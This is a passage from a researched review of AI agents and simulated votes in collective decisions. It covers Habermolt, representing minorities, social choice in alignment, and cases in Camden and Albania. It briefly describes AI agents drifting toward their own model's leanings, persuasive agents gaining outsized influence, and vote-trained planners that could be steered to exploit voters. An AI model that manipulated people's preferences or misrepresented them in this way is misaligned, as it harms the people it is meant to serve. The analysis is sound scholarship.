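Some evidence suggests that the agents' opinions reflect the underlying language models as well as the users. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions written without consulting the user had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

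Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who choose a topic and complete an interview may already hold more distinctive views. Still, 36 people would be very unlikely to open with the same phrase by chance. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, had an average similarity of 0.747, so the problem does not seem specific to one model.

### Models that judge models

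To test the voting stage, Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten discussions. Two language models acted as judges. For each agent, a judge read the user's profile and opinion and decided whether a statement represented her better than a basic one written by a single model. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Three of the ten methods show how far the judges differed:

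| Method | Preferred to basic statement (GPT judge) | Preferred to basic statement (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT, Claude) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habermolt's Schulze vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Single model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Single model, basic statement | 50% (by definition) | 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |

The researchers conclude that Habermolt's vote produces the most representative statements, and that agents do not recognize the specific statements as their own. Both judges support the first conclusion, but only the GPT judge supports the second. It chose the specific statement for 26% of agents, while the Claude judge chose it for 87%. This disagreement also weakens the researchers' broader claim that statements must lose some representativeness to gain practical detail.

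Agents represented the users, and other models then judged whether the result suited the users' profiles. No user rated any of the statements. If a profile had misdescribed its user, the agent and the judge would both have relied on the same mistake.

### Being represented in a discussion

Some systems let models represent people in a debate but do not take a vote. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, developed with the needs of United Nations officials in mind. Each agent has a demographic profile and an ethical framework. The agents debate a policy, and the system reports any remaining disagreement as a finding. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call the system "not a decision procedure" and warn against treating its output as a public consultation, because the agents carry the biases of the underlying models regardless of their prompts.

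In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked real people what it was like to have a representative. The 746 US participants each took part in three processes for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. A model drafted the final budget in all three processes, and nobody voted.

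On a ten-point scale, participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 with taking part themselves, 6.9 with having an agent speak for them and 6.1 with the single model. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, which matches their follow-up questionnaire. By the same calculation, agents closed 58% of the gap when participants compared the three processes directly, and 40% in ratings taken during the discussions. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, although one felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

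Having one agent each did not give people equal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budget came to each simulated person's preference. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. If people chose their own agents, those who could afford a more persuasive model might get more of what they wanted.

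A final vote would limit each agent to one ballot, but persuasive agents could still influence how the others vote and which options are on the ballot.

### How well the models match the people

A natural test of a model voter is whether it votes as the person would. Low and colleagues discuss a different standard, proposed by Jarrett and colleagues in 2025, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. By this standard, a wrong vote matters only if it changes the outcome, and a single one can do so when the result is close.

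It also matters who the errors affect. Suppose a model gets every voter wrong with the same probability, *e*. If a proposal's real share of the vote is *p*, its expected share in the simulated vote is

1/2 + (1 − 2*e*) × (*p* − 1/2).

Errors shrink the winning margin, but on average the same side still wins as long as *e* is below one half. With an error rate of 10%, a proposal with 45% support gets 46% in the simulation and still loses.

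Now suppose all the errors fall on a minority. In a town of 100 people, 30 belong to a minority that unanimously opposes a proposal. Among the other 70, 45 support it and 25 oppose it, so it should lose by 55 votes to 45. If the model predicts those 70 votes correctly but wrongly predicts that ten members of the minority support the proposal, as most of their neighbours do, it is again 90% accurate, but this time the proposal wins by 55 to 45.

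Recent research gives reason to expect such errors. Anthis and colleagues cite findings that leading models reflect a fairly narrow set of human values, that agents assigned political positions drift towards the model's own leanings during a debate, and that groups of agents can develop biases that none of them has alone. In their first experiment, simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because dividing a fixed sum forces people to disagree.

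*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports that agents told to apply different values still tended to favour the same option. In a child welfare scenario, using a different model for each set of values reduced the concentration of first choices from 70.9% to 46.1%. More varied votes are not necessarily more accurate, since the variety may come from quirks of the models rather than differences between people.

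There is much less direct evidence about minorities. Anthis and colleagues found that gender, race and ethnicity did not significantly predict which process people preferred, but people can be satisfied with an agent that represents them badly, especially if they never see how it would have voted. To learn whether agents represent minorities accurately, researchers would need to compare the agents' votes with people's own votes on the same options and report the errors separately for each group.

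Researchers can reduce some errors by relying on what people have done. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates lawmakers who judge a mediator's draft statements over five rounds, and takes each lawmaker's position from their recorded vote instead of letting the model guess it. This keeps the agent on the lawmaker's side of the issue, although the model could still misjudge which compromise the lawmaker would accept. The positions also stay fixed, whereas real people may change their minds. In the budget experiment, participants' own preferred allocations shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly, and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them.

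Tests against past decisions are also unreliable if the outcome is already in a model's training data. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which simulates South Korean citizens, checks for this by asking the models directly what a real citizens' panel recommended in 2017 about building two nuclear reactors. KITA AI can alter the details of a past case to see whether its proposals change accordingly.

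### Votes that search and votes that decide

How much these errors matter depends on what happens after the simulated vote:

| System | What the simulated vote determines | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic AI | Which redistribution rule the planner learns | New players vote on the rule |
| Habermas Machine | Which drafts people see | Members rank the remaining drafts |
| WeBuildAI | Which organization to recommend | Staff make the decision |
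| Habermolt | Which statement wins | The result stands unless users make corrections |
| Self-driving car system | Which accident the car chooses | The car acts |

When simulated votes only guide a search, people can still vote against an unpopular result. In Democratic AI's most unequal groups, for example, real players preferred liberal egalitarian division to HCRM, although HCRM had narrowly won the simulated elections. If the virtual players' votes had been final, those groups would have received HCRM without anyone learning that real players preferred the alternative.

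People cannot vote for an option that the search has already discarded. Researchers could estimate how often the search discards options people would have preferred by adding a few randomly chosen rejected options to the ballot. If people often ranked these above the simulated winners, using predicted votes to select the options would be making the final choice worse.

When simulated votes decide, the models' errors directly affect the outcome. For repeated decisions such as food deliveries, organizers could regularly ask a random sample of people to vote on real cases and compare their choices with their models'. This would be far less work than consulting everyone every time, and would show whether the models served some groups worse than others. The self-driving car system would be harder to check, because people can judge its choices only in hypothetical accidents or after a real one.

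## What winning a vote shows about value alignment

Researchers designed Democratic AI, HCMD-zero and the Habermas Machine to produce results that the people affected would approve of, and used votes to check whether they did. The AI Economist's researchers chose its goal themselves and never asked whether people agreed with it. Balaguer and colleagues treat voting as a way to measure how well a mechanism matches the values of the people who use it. If they are right, measurement can replace some of the argument over whose values an AI system should follow.

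### The case for a vote

Koster and colleagues point out that the AI researchers who choose a system's values may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population. A researcher who cares more about equality than output will reward a planner for equality, whatever the players think. Koster and colleagues instead rewarded their planner for votes. Societies already vote to elect representatives, decide public policy and make legal judgements, so the method settles conflicts in a familiar way and doesn't require anyone to establish first which side is right.

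A vote can also go against the researchers. They froze HCRM before the vote, and in the most unequal groups it had no reliable lead over liberal egalitarian division. HCRM did not match any of the theories of justice they had started with. The voters had tried both rules, had money at stake and gained nothing by voting dishonestly. A vote under these conditions is much better evidence of approval than a researcher's opinion that a rule is fair.

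Winning a vote is evidence that particular people, choosing between particular rules, approved of the winner. To conclude that the winning rule is aligned with human values, one must also assume that the researchers asked the right people the right question, that adding up votes is a fair way to combine the answers, that the votes express values, and that discussion would not have changed how people voted.

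### What researchers still choose

Koster and colleagues write that their approach spares researchers from choosing an objective for each problem. But they still chose the electorate, the rival rules, the voting rule and the formula for how virtual players voted. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who trains a system on preferences must decide which groups to sample and how to combine their answers.

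The voting rule alone can determine the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs resolves the majority cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

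Democratic AI avoided this problem by offering two rules at a time. But in the example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so whoever chooses which two options to put to a vote can choose the winner.

A model of the voters can also introduce its own errors. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a proof that a linear reward model, which scores each response with a weighted sum of its features, can rank one response above another that everyone preferred. Because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, the best overall fit can get a unanimous one wrong. HCMD-zero's model of votes was also a weighted sum, though there is no sign that it had this error.

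The best reply is that every method requires such choices, and most methods hide them. For example, companies commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. RLHF treats disagreement between people as noise around a single correct answer.

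Halpern and colleagues show that training a reward model on people's comparisons of responses amounts to using a voting rule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank responses exactly as a Borda count would. If developers first replace each set of conflicting answers with the majority's choice, the scores instead rank responses by how many two-way majority votes they would win. A developer who only meant to tidy the data could therefore change the voting rule.

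Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to choose the rule openly. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of responses, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Democratic AI already uses an openly chosen rule, and other researchers could repeat its election with different voters or rival rules. HCMD-zero went further by training without a rival chosen by the researchers. Voting moves the researchers' influence from the outcome to the procedure, which is an improvement as long as others can inspect and change the procedure.

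### Majorities and strength of preference

Suppose a new rule gives three players one extra coin each and takes ten from the fourth. It wins by three votes to one, although the group loses seven coins overall. The vote would be the same if the fourth player lost only one coin, because adding up votes counts how many people gain and lose, but not how much.

Democratic AI's training objective also barely penalized the planner for taking more from a player who was already likely to vote against it. A virtual player whose relative payout over ten rounds is 2 points lower under the planner's rule than under the rival rule has a 6% chance of voting for the planner's rule. If the planner takes far more from her, it loses at most another 0.06 of a vote in expectation.

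The rule trained on rational players lost the vote, and Koster and colleagues conclude from this that people do not prefer a rule that serves only the poorer majority. But the head player was protected in the game because the others needed her coins, and that depended on her wealth. In a group with three rich players and one poor one, the poor player could stop contributing and the others would lose very little.

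Koster and colleagues accept that their method may favour "the many at the expense of the few", but argue that this is less of a problem in their game because they chose endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. That argument is reasonable for a question about rich and poor, but it does not help ethnic minorities, disabled people or anyone else who is both disadvantaged and outnumbered. To make the method suitable for general use, the researchers suggest adding protections to the objective, as laws protect minorities in a democracy.

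There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to different rules. Suppose four rules would leave the players with these coins:

| Rule | Each of three players | Fourth player | Total | Product of all four | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 1 | 37 | 1,728 | 1 |
| B | 11 | 5 | 38 | 6,655 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 37 | 7,000 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 32 | 4,096 | 8 |

A beats each of the others by three votes to one. Maximizing the total, the utilitarian objective, selects B. Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of everyone's results, selects C because one very low result makes the product small. Maximizing the lowest result selects D, which gives the group six fewer coins than B. These three objectives correspond to settings of the formula that Bakker and colleagues tried in the predecessor of the Habermas Machine.

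Legal protections, by contrast, usually put some outcomes off limits. If no rule may leave a player with fewer than six coins, only C and D remain, and C wins the vote. The proportional veto core similarly lets minorities block options, though it relies on rankings instead of a fixed minimum.

A limit of this kind seems the most natural addition to Democratic AI, because it still lets voters choose among acceptable rules. But someone has to set the limit. Unless people also vote on the amendments, each one gives researchers back part of the decision that the vote was supposed to take from them.

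### What votes cannot reveal

In the redistribution game, researchers can use the number of coins each player receives as input to these formulas. When people choose between written statements or chatbot responses, there are no coins to count, and a single comparison does not show how much anyone cares about the choice.

Halpern and colleagues give the example of two populations that each split evenly between two responses. In one, everyone is indifferent and chooses more or less at random. In the other, half the people strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. Collecting one answer per person gives the same result in both cases, although a response that everyone finds acceptable may be a better choice than one that half the population hates.

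Asking the same people to compare the two responses again can help, because those who were indifferent would often switch, while those with strong preferences rarely would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also provide the missing information, and the time they take to answer may give some indication of it.

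*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far a system falls short of the highest average utility it could achieve if it knew everyone's utilities. Distortion is that highest average divided by the average the system actually achieves, so a distortion of 2 means that people get, on average, half the utility that was possible.

Halpern and colleagues describe bounds on the worst case, scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and using a number, η, for how reliably people choose the response they prefer. If η is 20, someone who values one response 0.1 more than another chooses it 88% of the time. When η is large, the worst-case distortion of standard reward learning is at least about η, and may grow as fast as η². With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. For η = 20, the distortion is therefore roughly 20 or more for the standard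 method and 10 for the best possible one.

More reliable choices make matters worse because, when people always choose the response they prefer, however slightly, their choices contain no information about how much they prefer it. These losses are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

The method that achieves the lower bound, Nash learning from human feedback, works much like HCMD-zero. It trains a language model in contests against versions of itself and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average. If there is a majority cycle, the resulting policy picks at random among several responses instead of producing a single winner.

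Asking people directly how much they care can give them a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a response out of ten. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the system takes the average, she can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Taking the median removes the reason to exaggerate, because the result stays at 6 whatever she reports, but it also ignores how strongly she objects. An ordinary vote likewise gives people no reason to exaggerate and ignores how strongly they feel.

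### Self-interest and justice

A person can vote for a rule because it is just or because it pays her more. In Democratic AI's pilot sessions, relative payout (a player's payout divided by her endowment) best predicted players' votes. Each player's endowment was the same under both rules, so the rule that paid her more coins also gave her the higher relative payout. The finding is therefore what one would expect if players cared only about their own returns, even though dividing by endowment may look like a concern for fairness.

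The virtual players considered only their own payouts when they voted, and none would accept a smaller payout to avoid a rule that treated someone unfairly. Ideas of justice could therefore affect training only through the contributions the virtual players had learned to imitate. In HCMD-zero, Balaguer and colleagues handled this more carefully by modelling votes and contributions separately, because people may want different things for themselves and for their group.

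*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. It gives the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, but their answers would be a better guide to what they enjoy than to whether a company should offer such a model.

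The distinction affects how votes should count. If people vote on their interests, the size of each person's gain or loss matters, and a simple count leaves it out. Equal weight is easier to defend if they vote on what they think is just, since having more to gain doesn't make someone a better judge. Conitzer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that groups often get more accurate answers to factual questions by voting. Democratic AI's players seem to have voted mostly on their interests, but the researchers counted their votes equally, as if they were judgements.

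Self-interested votes still have some value, because a rule that works against most of the people living under it will probably not last. Citizens also vote partly on their own interests in ordinary elections, and some players did consider fairness. HCRM's victories are good evidence that it served most players' interests as they saw them, but much weaker evidence that they thought it was just.

Researchers could test this by holding the vote before players know who will be rich. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person who had an equal chance of being anyone in a group, and was neutral about risk, would want the highest average result. In the table of four rules, she would choose B. A more cautious person might choose C or D, but hardly anyone would choose A, although it wins when people know their positions. Researchers could also ask spectators, who have nothing to gain from either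 rule.

### Votes without discussion

Tacchetti and colleagues grant that training on votes alone is a limited form of democracy. They suggest choosing stakeholders carefully, developing better voting rules and selecting representatives by lot. They also hope that language models will help people reach agreement by deliberating.

Discussion matters for value alignment because it can change which policy the majority supports. In the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, support for easier entry for asylum seekers grew from a minority to a majority, so a system that followed majority opinion would have adopted a different policy after the sessions than before them.

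One answer is to follow the later view because it is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. People's preferences can also change because they adapt to what is available or live in oppressive or addictive circumstances, and such changes do not make the new preferences more rational than the old ones. An AI system that takes part in the discussion might also shift people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. There is no agreed test for which changes are legitimate.

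Voting without discussion avoids this risk, and Democratic AI's players had direct experience of the rules, which citizens debating a new policy usually lack. Researchers could combine the two approaches by having players vote after twenty rounds, discuss the rules and then vote again. This would show whether players still favored HCRM after arguing about fairness. Head players could explain why they had stopped contributing, and tail players might change their minds about how much to take from them.

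### Whether preferences are the right target

Conitzer and colleagues assume that AI systems should respond to what people want, and ask how to combine conflicting answers. They expect a principled method to be fairer, miss fewer important considerations and win broader acceptance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for alignment.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences misses those values and reasons and cannot tell which preferences deserve to be satisfied. Even in RLHF, people usually judge which response is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they personally want. Their answers are evidence about a standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI should be aligned with that standard.

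One proposal is that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, might refuse to help an angry user hurt someone, even if the user strongly wanted it to. When a user has to choose between options that are hard to compare, the assistant would help her think it through without claiming to know which is best.

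*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) renews the criticism, arguing that even methods designed to reflect a range of views usually treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

In the redistribution game, this approach would start with what makes a good referee. Players might agree that a referee should treat equal contributions equally, explain its decisions and give anyone it excludes a way back in. The network in the common-pool study could have won a vote and still failed by these standards, because it earned players a lot of money but sometimes excluded people for no apparent reason.

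However, people disagree about standards as well as outcomes. If everyone has to agree, any one person can block a decision. Otherwise, the group needs a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. People could first vote on a set of principles, which would then act as the "voters" that rank an AI system's responses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also avoid some conflicts by having many AI systems, each with its own standards. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who split up and go to different restaurants. Separate systems could work for chatbots, but people who share a fund or pay the same tax cannot each have their own rule.

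Social choice theory is therefore hard to avoid even if preferences are the wrong target. The criticism of preferences applies more to the question people are asked. Democratic AI asked players which referee they wanted to play under again. If it had asked which referee treated everyone acceptably, a different one might have won.

### The cases compared

The methods differ most in how much people discuss before a vote and in what the result decides:

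| Case | What is searched | Who votes | On what | Discussion | What the result binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic AI | Redistribution rules | Players in groups of four | The learned rule or a rival | None | The odds of each rule returning for four rounds |
| HCMD-zero | Redistribution rules | Players in groups of four | Two games under one rule in training, then two different rules | None | Which rule runs one more game |
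| AI Economist | Tax schedules | Nobody | Nothing | None | Nothing outside the game |
| Common-pool planner | Ways to share a renewable pool | Nobody, though players rate the rules | Nothing | None | Nothing outside the game |
| Habermas Machine | Group statements | Group members, after simulated votes | Four drafts, then revised versions | Private written critiques | Nothing |
| Generative social choice | Slates of statements | Nobody, though a model predicts ratings and new participants rate the slate | Nothing | None | Nothing |
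| WeBuildAI | Recipients for each donation | Models of the people involved | Possible recipients | None at the vote | Nothing, since staff decide |
| LLM Economist | Tax schedules | Language models playing workers | Who sets the next year's taxes | Candidates publish their reasoning | Taxes in the simulation |
| Habermolt | Group statements | AI agents acting for users | Statements by the agents | Agents share written opinions | Which statement stands, until rankings change |
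| Self-driving car system | Responses to an emergency | A combined model of website visitors | Possible accidents | None | What the car does |

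## AI that proposes policy and AI that decides it

In most of the cases so far, the result of the vote bound nobody outside the experiment. Koster and colleagues describe Democratic AI as a research method for designing mechanisms, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere", and write that their results do not support an "AI government" in which autonomous agents make policy without human intervention. They follow a tradition in the study of technocracy (rule by experts) that separates developing a policy from implementing it. Under this division, AI may help develop a policy, but elected representatives remain responsible for implementing it.

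### Five questions about control

That distinction leaves out a step. With a new tax schedule, somebody drafts it, a parliament adopts it, and a tax office applies it to each taxpayer. An AI system could have a part in any of these steps, so it helps to ask more specific questions:

- Who sets the goal?
- Who drafts the options?
- Who chooses between them?
- Who can reverse the choice?
- Who answers for it if it goes wrong?

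In Democratic AI, the researchers set the goal of winning votes, the network produced the rule, and the players' votes determined how likely the rule was to be used again. Nobody could reverse the result, but it lasted only four rounds and involved small sums. For such a rule to become a tax, a legislature would have to adopt it and ministers would have to defend it, and the legislature could later repeal it.

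The answers can also differ from the formal legal arrangement. A minister may have the legal power to choose, but if a machine supplies the only workable option, the minister has little real choice.

### For and against AI technocracy

The political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra defended a form of AI technocracy in 2020. He argued that AI already outperforms people at some tasks that require strategic reasoning and the analysis of huge amounts of data, and that few activities require these more than politics. Governments have to balance short-term and long-term effects that they do not fully understand, and a capable AI system might do this better. It could also be faster and more consistent. For example, a single program could treat identical benefit claims the same way, which fifty caseworkers may not do.

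Sætra considered objections about participation, legitimacy, transparency and accountability, and the objection that machines are not moral beings. He concluded that none of them defeats the idea, provided that people control society's direction and fundamental goals and have mechanisms for control and backup. His defence also depends on AI being able to form good policy. In terms of the five questions, AI would draft and choose policies, while people would set the goals and could reverse the choices.

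Letting people set the goals and a machine decide the rest assumes that the goals can be settled in advance, which is doubtful. Most voters want both a productive economy and a fairly equal one. The AI Economist's planner pursued both by maximizing productivity multiplied by equality, but that formula also fixed how much of one to give up for the other. A voter can want both without accepting that trade-off. Many political disagreements are about such trade-offs, and they come up again with each new decision.

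In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued against "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He held that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand how they are made and take part, and that relying on algorithms threatens this even when the results are good. He considered both resisting such systems and adapting to them, for example by making them easier to understand, but doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value in public decision-making.

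Danaher's objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Few people take part in setting the timing of traffic lights, and the public loses little if a program does it. People would lose much more if a program decided who should pay for elderly care. Consistency is also a drawback when a program makes a mistake, because the mistake affects every claim of the same kind, not just those in one caseworker's office, until somebody notices.

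### The Waves trial in Camden

Waves is a method that alternates between online surveys open to all residents and discussions in a small panel. It was first tested in Camden, a London borough, between September 2025 and March 2026, and paying for care was one of the subjects. The think tank Demos led the programme with funding from Google.org and chose the technology. When the trial began, Camden Council (2025) announced that it would use "the power of AI" to let thousands of residents shape decisions about care.

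Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), a report on the process, describes four phases:

| Phase | Residents | Tools | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September–October 2025 | Over 1,200 | Remesh | 2,235 priorities, grouped into ten themes |
| November–December 2025 | 41 | Zoom, PSi, KnowMore | A ranking of the themes, and 142 proposed actions |
| January–February 2026 | Over 550 | Remesh | Comments on the findings so far |
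| February–March 2026 | 30 | Zoom | 28 expectations of the council, government and others |

The Sortition Foundation selected the panel from nearly 800 people who had answered the first survey and wanted to do more. It invited 50, of whom 41 took part and 30 returned for the last phase.

The AI tools did much less than the announcement suggested. Remesh, a survey platform, shows each resident a sample of other people's answers to agree or disagree with, and an algorithm predicts how that resident would vote on the rest. This resembles the simulated elections in the Habermas Machine. But the council did not use the predicted votes because the provider did not resolve the council's technical questions.

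PSi places people in small audio discussions without a facilitator, has them vote, and eliminates the least popular ideas after each round. The council had reasonable confidence in the ranking of the ten themes. However, residents had four ten-minute rounds to rank 71 actions, and many never discussed some of the ideas. The platform's AI analysis also needed manual checking. The council concluded that the format was "ultimately not fit for our purpose".

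The third tool, KnowMore, used generative AI and a fixed set of trusted documents to answer questions. Hardly anyone used it. Some residents said they had no time or did not find it useful, and others were not comfortable with the interface.

Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* compares discussions with and without trained facilitators. In the sessions without them, 83% to 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views. But there were long silences, and one participant noticed two others who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Demos considers it an open question whether groups can manage without a facilitator.

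For the last phase, the council returned to Zoom, where residents drafted and revised their expectations, then voted on them using Zoom's ordinary polling feature. The residents had decided that 73% agreement would count as consensus, so they chose part of their own voting rule, unlike the voters in Democratic AI. Support ranged from 83% to 97% across five areas, or 25 to 29 people if all 30 voted. The council gives no separate figures for the 28 expectations, some of which may have had less support than the area they belonged to.

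### What the council decided

Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the report to the council's cabinet, presents the findings for noting and "does not seek a formal decision". According to the official record on opengovernment.network's *We Care* (2026), the cabinet noted the findings on 6 July 2026, agreed to promote them to national politicians, and recommended a debate in the full council.

The findings are supposed to inform the borough's next adult social care strategy, which should go to the cabinet for approval in 2027. The council also promised to bring the participants back together in autumn 2026 and tell them what had happened as a result.

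Camden's elected councillors therefore kept all their authority. The residents drafted the text, the councillors can ignore it, and voters can hold them responsible if they do. There was little danger of AI taking over the decision. A greater risk is that the process changes nothing after more than 1,500 people gave their time to it.

The available assessments come from organizations involved in the trial, and there seems to be no independent evaluation so far. New Local, another partner, is collecting lessons for a toolkit for other councils. In the final survey, all the panel members felt their views had been taken into account, and 93% thought the outcome fairly reflected the discussions. These members had stayed to the end and may have been more satisfied than the 11 who left, although the council attributes the departures mainly to changes in people's lives.

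The council still prefers in-person or hybrid participation to a fully digital process. Demos is more enthusiastic. In August 2026, its *Devolution done wrong risks a democratic black hole* urged the government to draw on innovations such as Waves in its devolution plans.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government went much further, at least formally. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services. Diella had started as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on the state's online portal. According to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, Rama praised it as having no personal interests, while the opposition called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional".

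Published accounts conflict on what Diella is allowed to decide. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, as reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported at the time, and the government gave no details of how people would supervise it. MIR Online reports that procurement will not be left to Diella alone. Respekt's *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, a Czech magazine article from 2026, states that Diella already assesses tenders.

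The government's own description is more modest. In the Media and Information Agency's undated statement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister says the government aims to bring AI into procurement in autumn of the following year. The statement does not mention Diella.

Diella appears in public as a minister. It presented a new model of centralized procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, that will join Diella in the new system, as 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports. But none of these accounts describes a contract that Diella awarded on its own, so for now the case is better evidence of how a government can present AI than of how AI governs.

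24 Orë, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money.

Whatever the truth of these accusations, procurement can be corrupt even when a program that takes no bribes awards the contracts, because an official can rig the criteria. Suppose a tender for office software requires ten years' experience with a product that only one company sells. An AI system that applied the criteria perfectly would give that company the contract every time, and the result would look impartial.

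If Diella did award contracts, it would also be making decisions that Koster and colleagues reserve for people. Democratic AI proposes rules for others to use, while Diella would apply rules that people had written. This could be acceptable for simple purchases, if losing bidders could see the reasons and appeal to a person. But a parliament can question a human minister and force her to resign, whereas removing a program punishes nobody. Unless a named person is responsible for Diella's decisions, the title of minister makes it harder to see who should answer for them.

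### Whether people accept decisions by AI

The players in Democratic AI did not know which referee was a machine, so their votes cannot show whether people would accept a machine as a decision-maker. Koster and colleagues leave that question open, but cite evidence that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for humans.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested this more directly in a 2020 survey experiment about decisions in the European Union. They compared the existing institutions with an AI system deciding alone and with a combination of the two. Respondents considered the existing institutions the most democratic, but rated the combination about as highly for the quality of its process and results. They tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

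This suggests that people care more about whether elected representatives stay involved than about whether a machine takes part. However, the experiment predates the current generation of language models, and people's trust in AI may have risen or fallen since then.

The budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests something similar, since participants preferred taking part themselves to leaving the budget to a model. But the resulting budget did not affect anyone in the experiment.

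It is also easier to accept a hypothetical decision than a real one that goes against you. In a stricter test, researchers would ask people who had just lost money under a rule whether they accepted the outcome, and would randomly vary what those people were told about who made the rule. They could do this in the redistribution game by telling some players that a machine had designed the rule, others that a machine had designed it and an elected player had approved it, and others that a person had designed and approved it. If the rule and the payouts were the same, any difference in acceptance would come from what players were told about AI's role.

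The institutions behind a system probably matter as well. When Rama announced Diella, reporter.gr quoted social media users who predicted that even Diella would be corrupt in Albania. They seemed to distrust the government more than the technology.

### Whoever controls the options

Giving people the final decision protects them only if they have real alternatives. In the 1970s, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much power someone has when they write a proposal that others can only accept or reject.

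Suppose a town spends £4 million a year on parks. Each voter has an ideal amount and prefers whichever option is closer to it, and the median voter's ideal is £6 million. An official who wants to spend £9 million can propose £7.9 million. The median voter votes yes because this is £1.9 million from her ideal, while current spending is £2 million from it. Everyone who wants to spend more than she does also votes yes. The proposal wins a majority, although £6 million would have beaten it if anyone had proposed that.

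The official has even more power when the current situation is bad. If the town spent only £2 million, she could propose the full £9 million and win.

A proposer who wants to use the vote for her own ends has to know what voters will accept, and virtual players and reward models can predict that. Democratic AI's planner was trained only to win votes. But someone could use the same method to train a planner that maximizes a company's revenue, or a party's spending on its own supporters, as long as the proposal still gets 51% of the predicted votes. People would freely approve the result, and the designer would have taken nearly everything they were willing to give up. The vote alone would not reveal this, so it matters who sets the planner's goal even when people vote on its proposals.

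Human staff can influence the options in the same way. In Camden, the project team reduced the panel's 142 proposed actions to 71 by merging duplicates, according to the council's impact report, also called *We Care* (2026). In the vote that followed, the top action was for the council to bring more care in-house. None of the 28 final expectations has this in its title, and the closest ones concern checking the quality of care providers and involving residents in commissioning.

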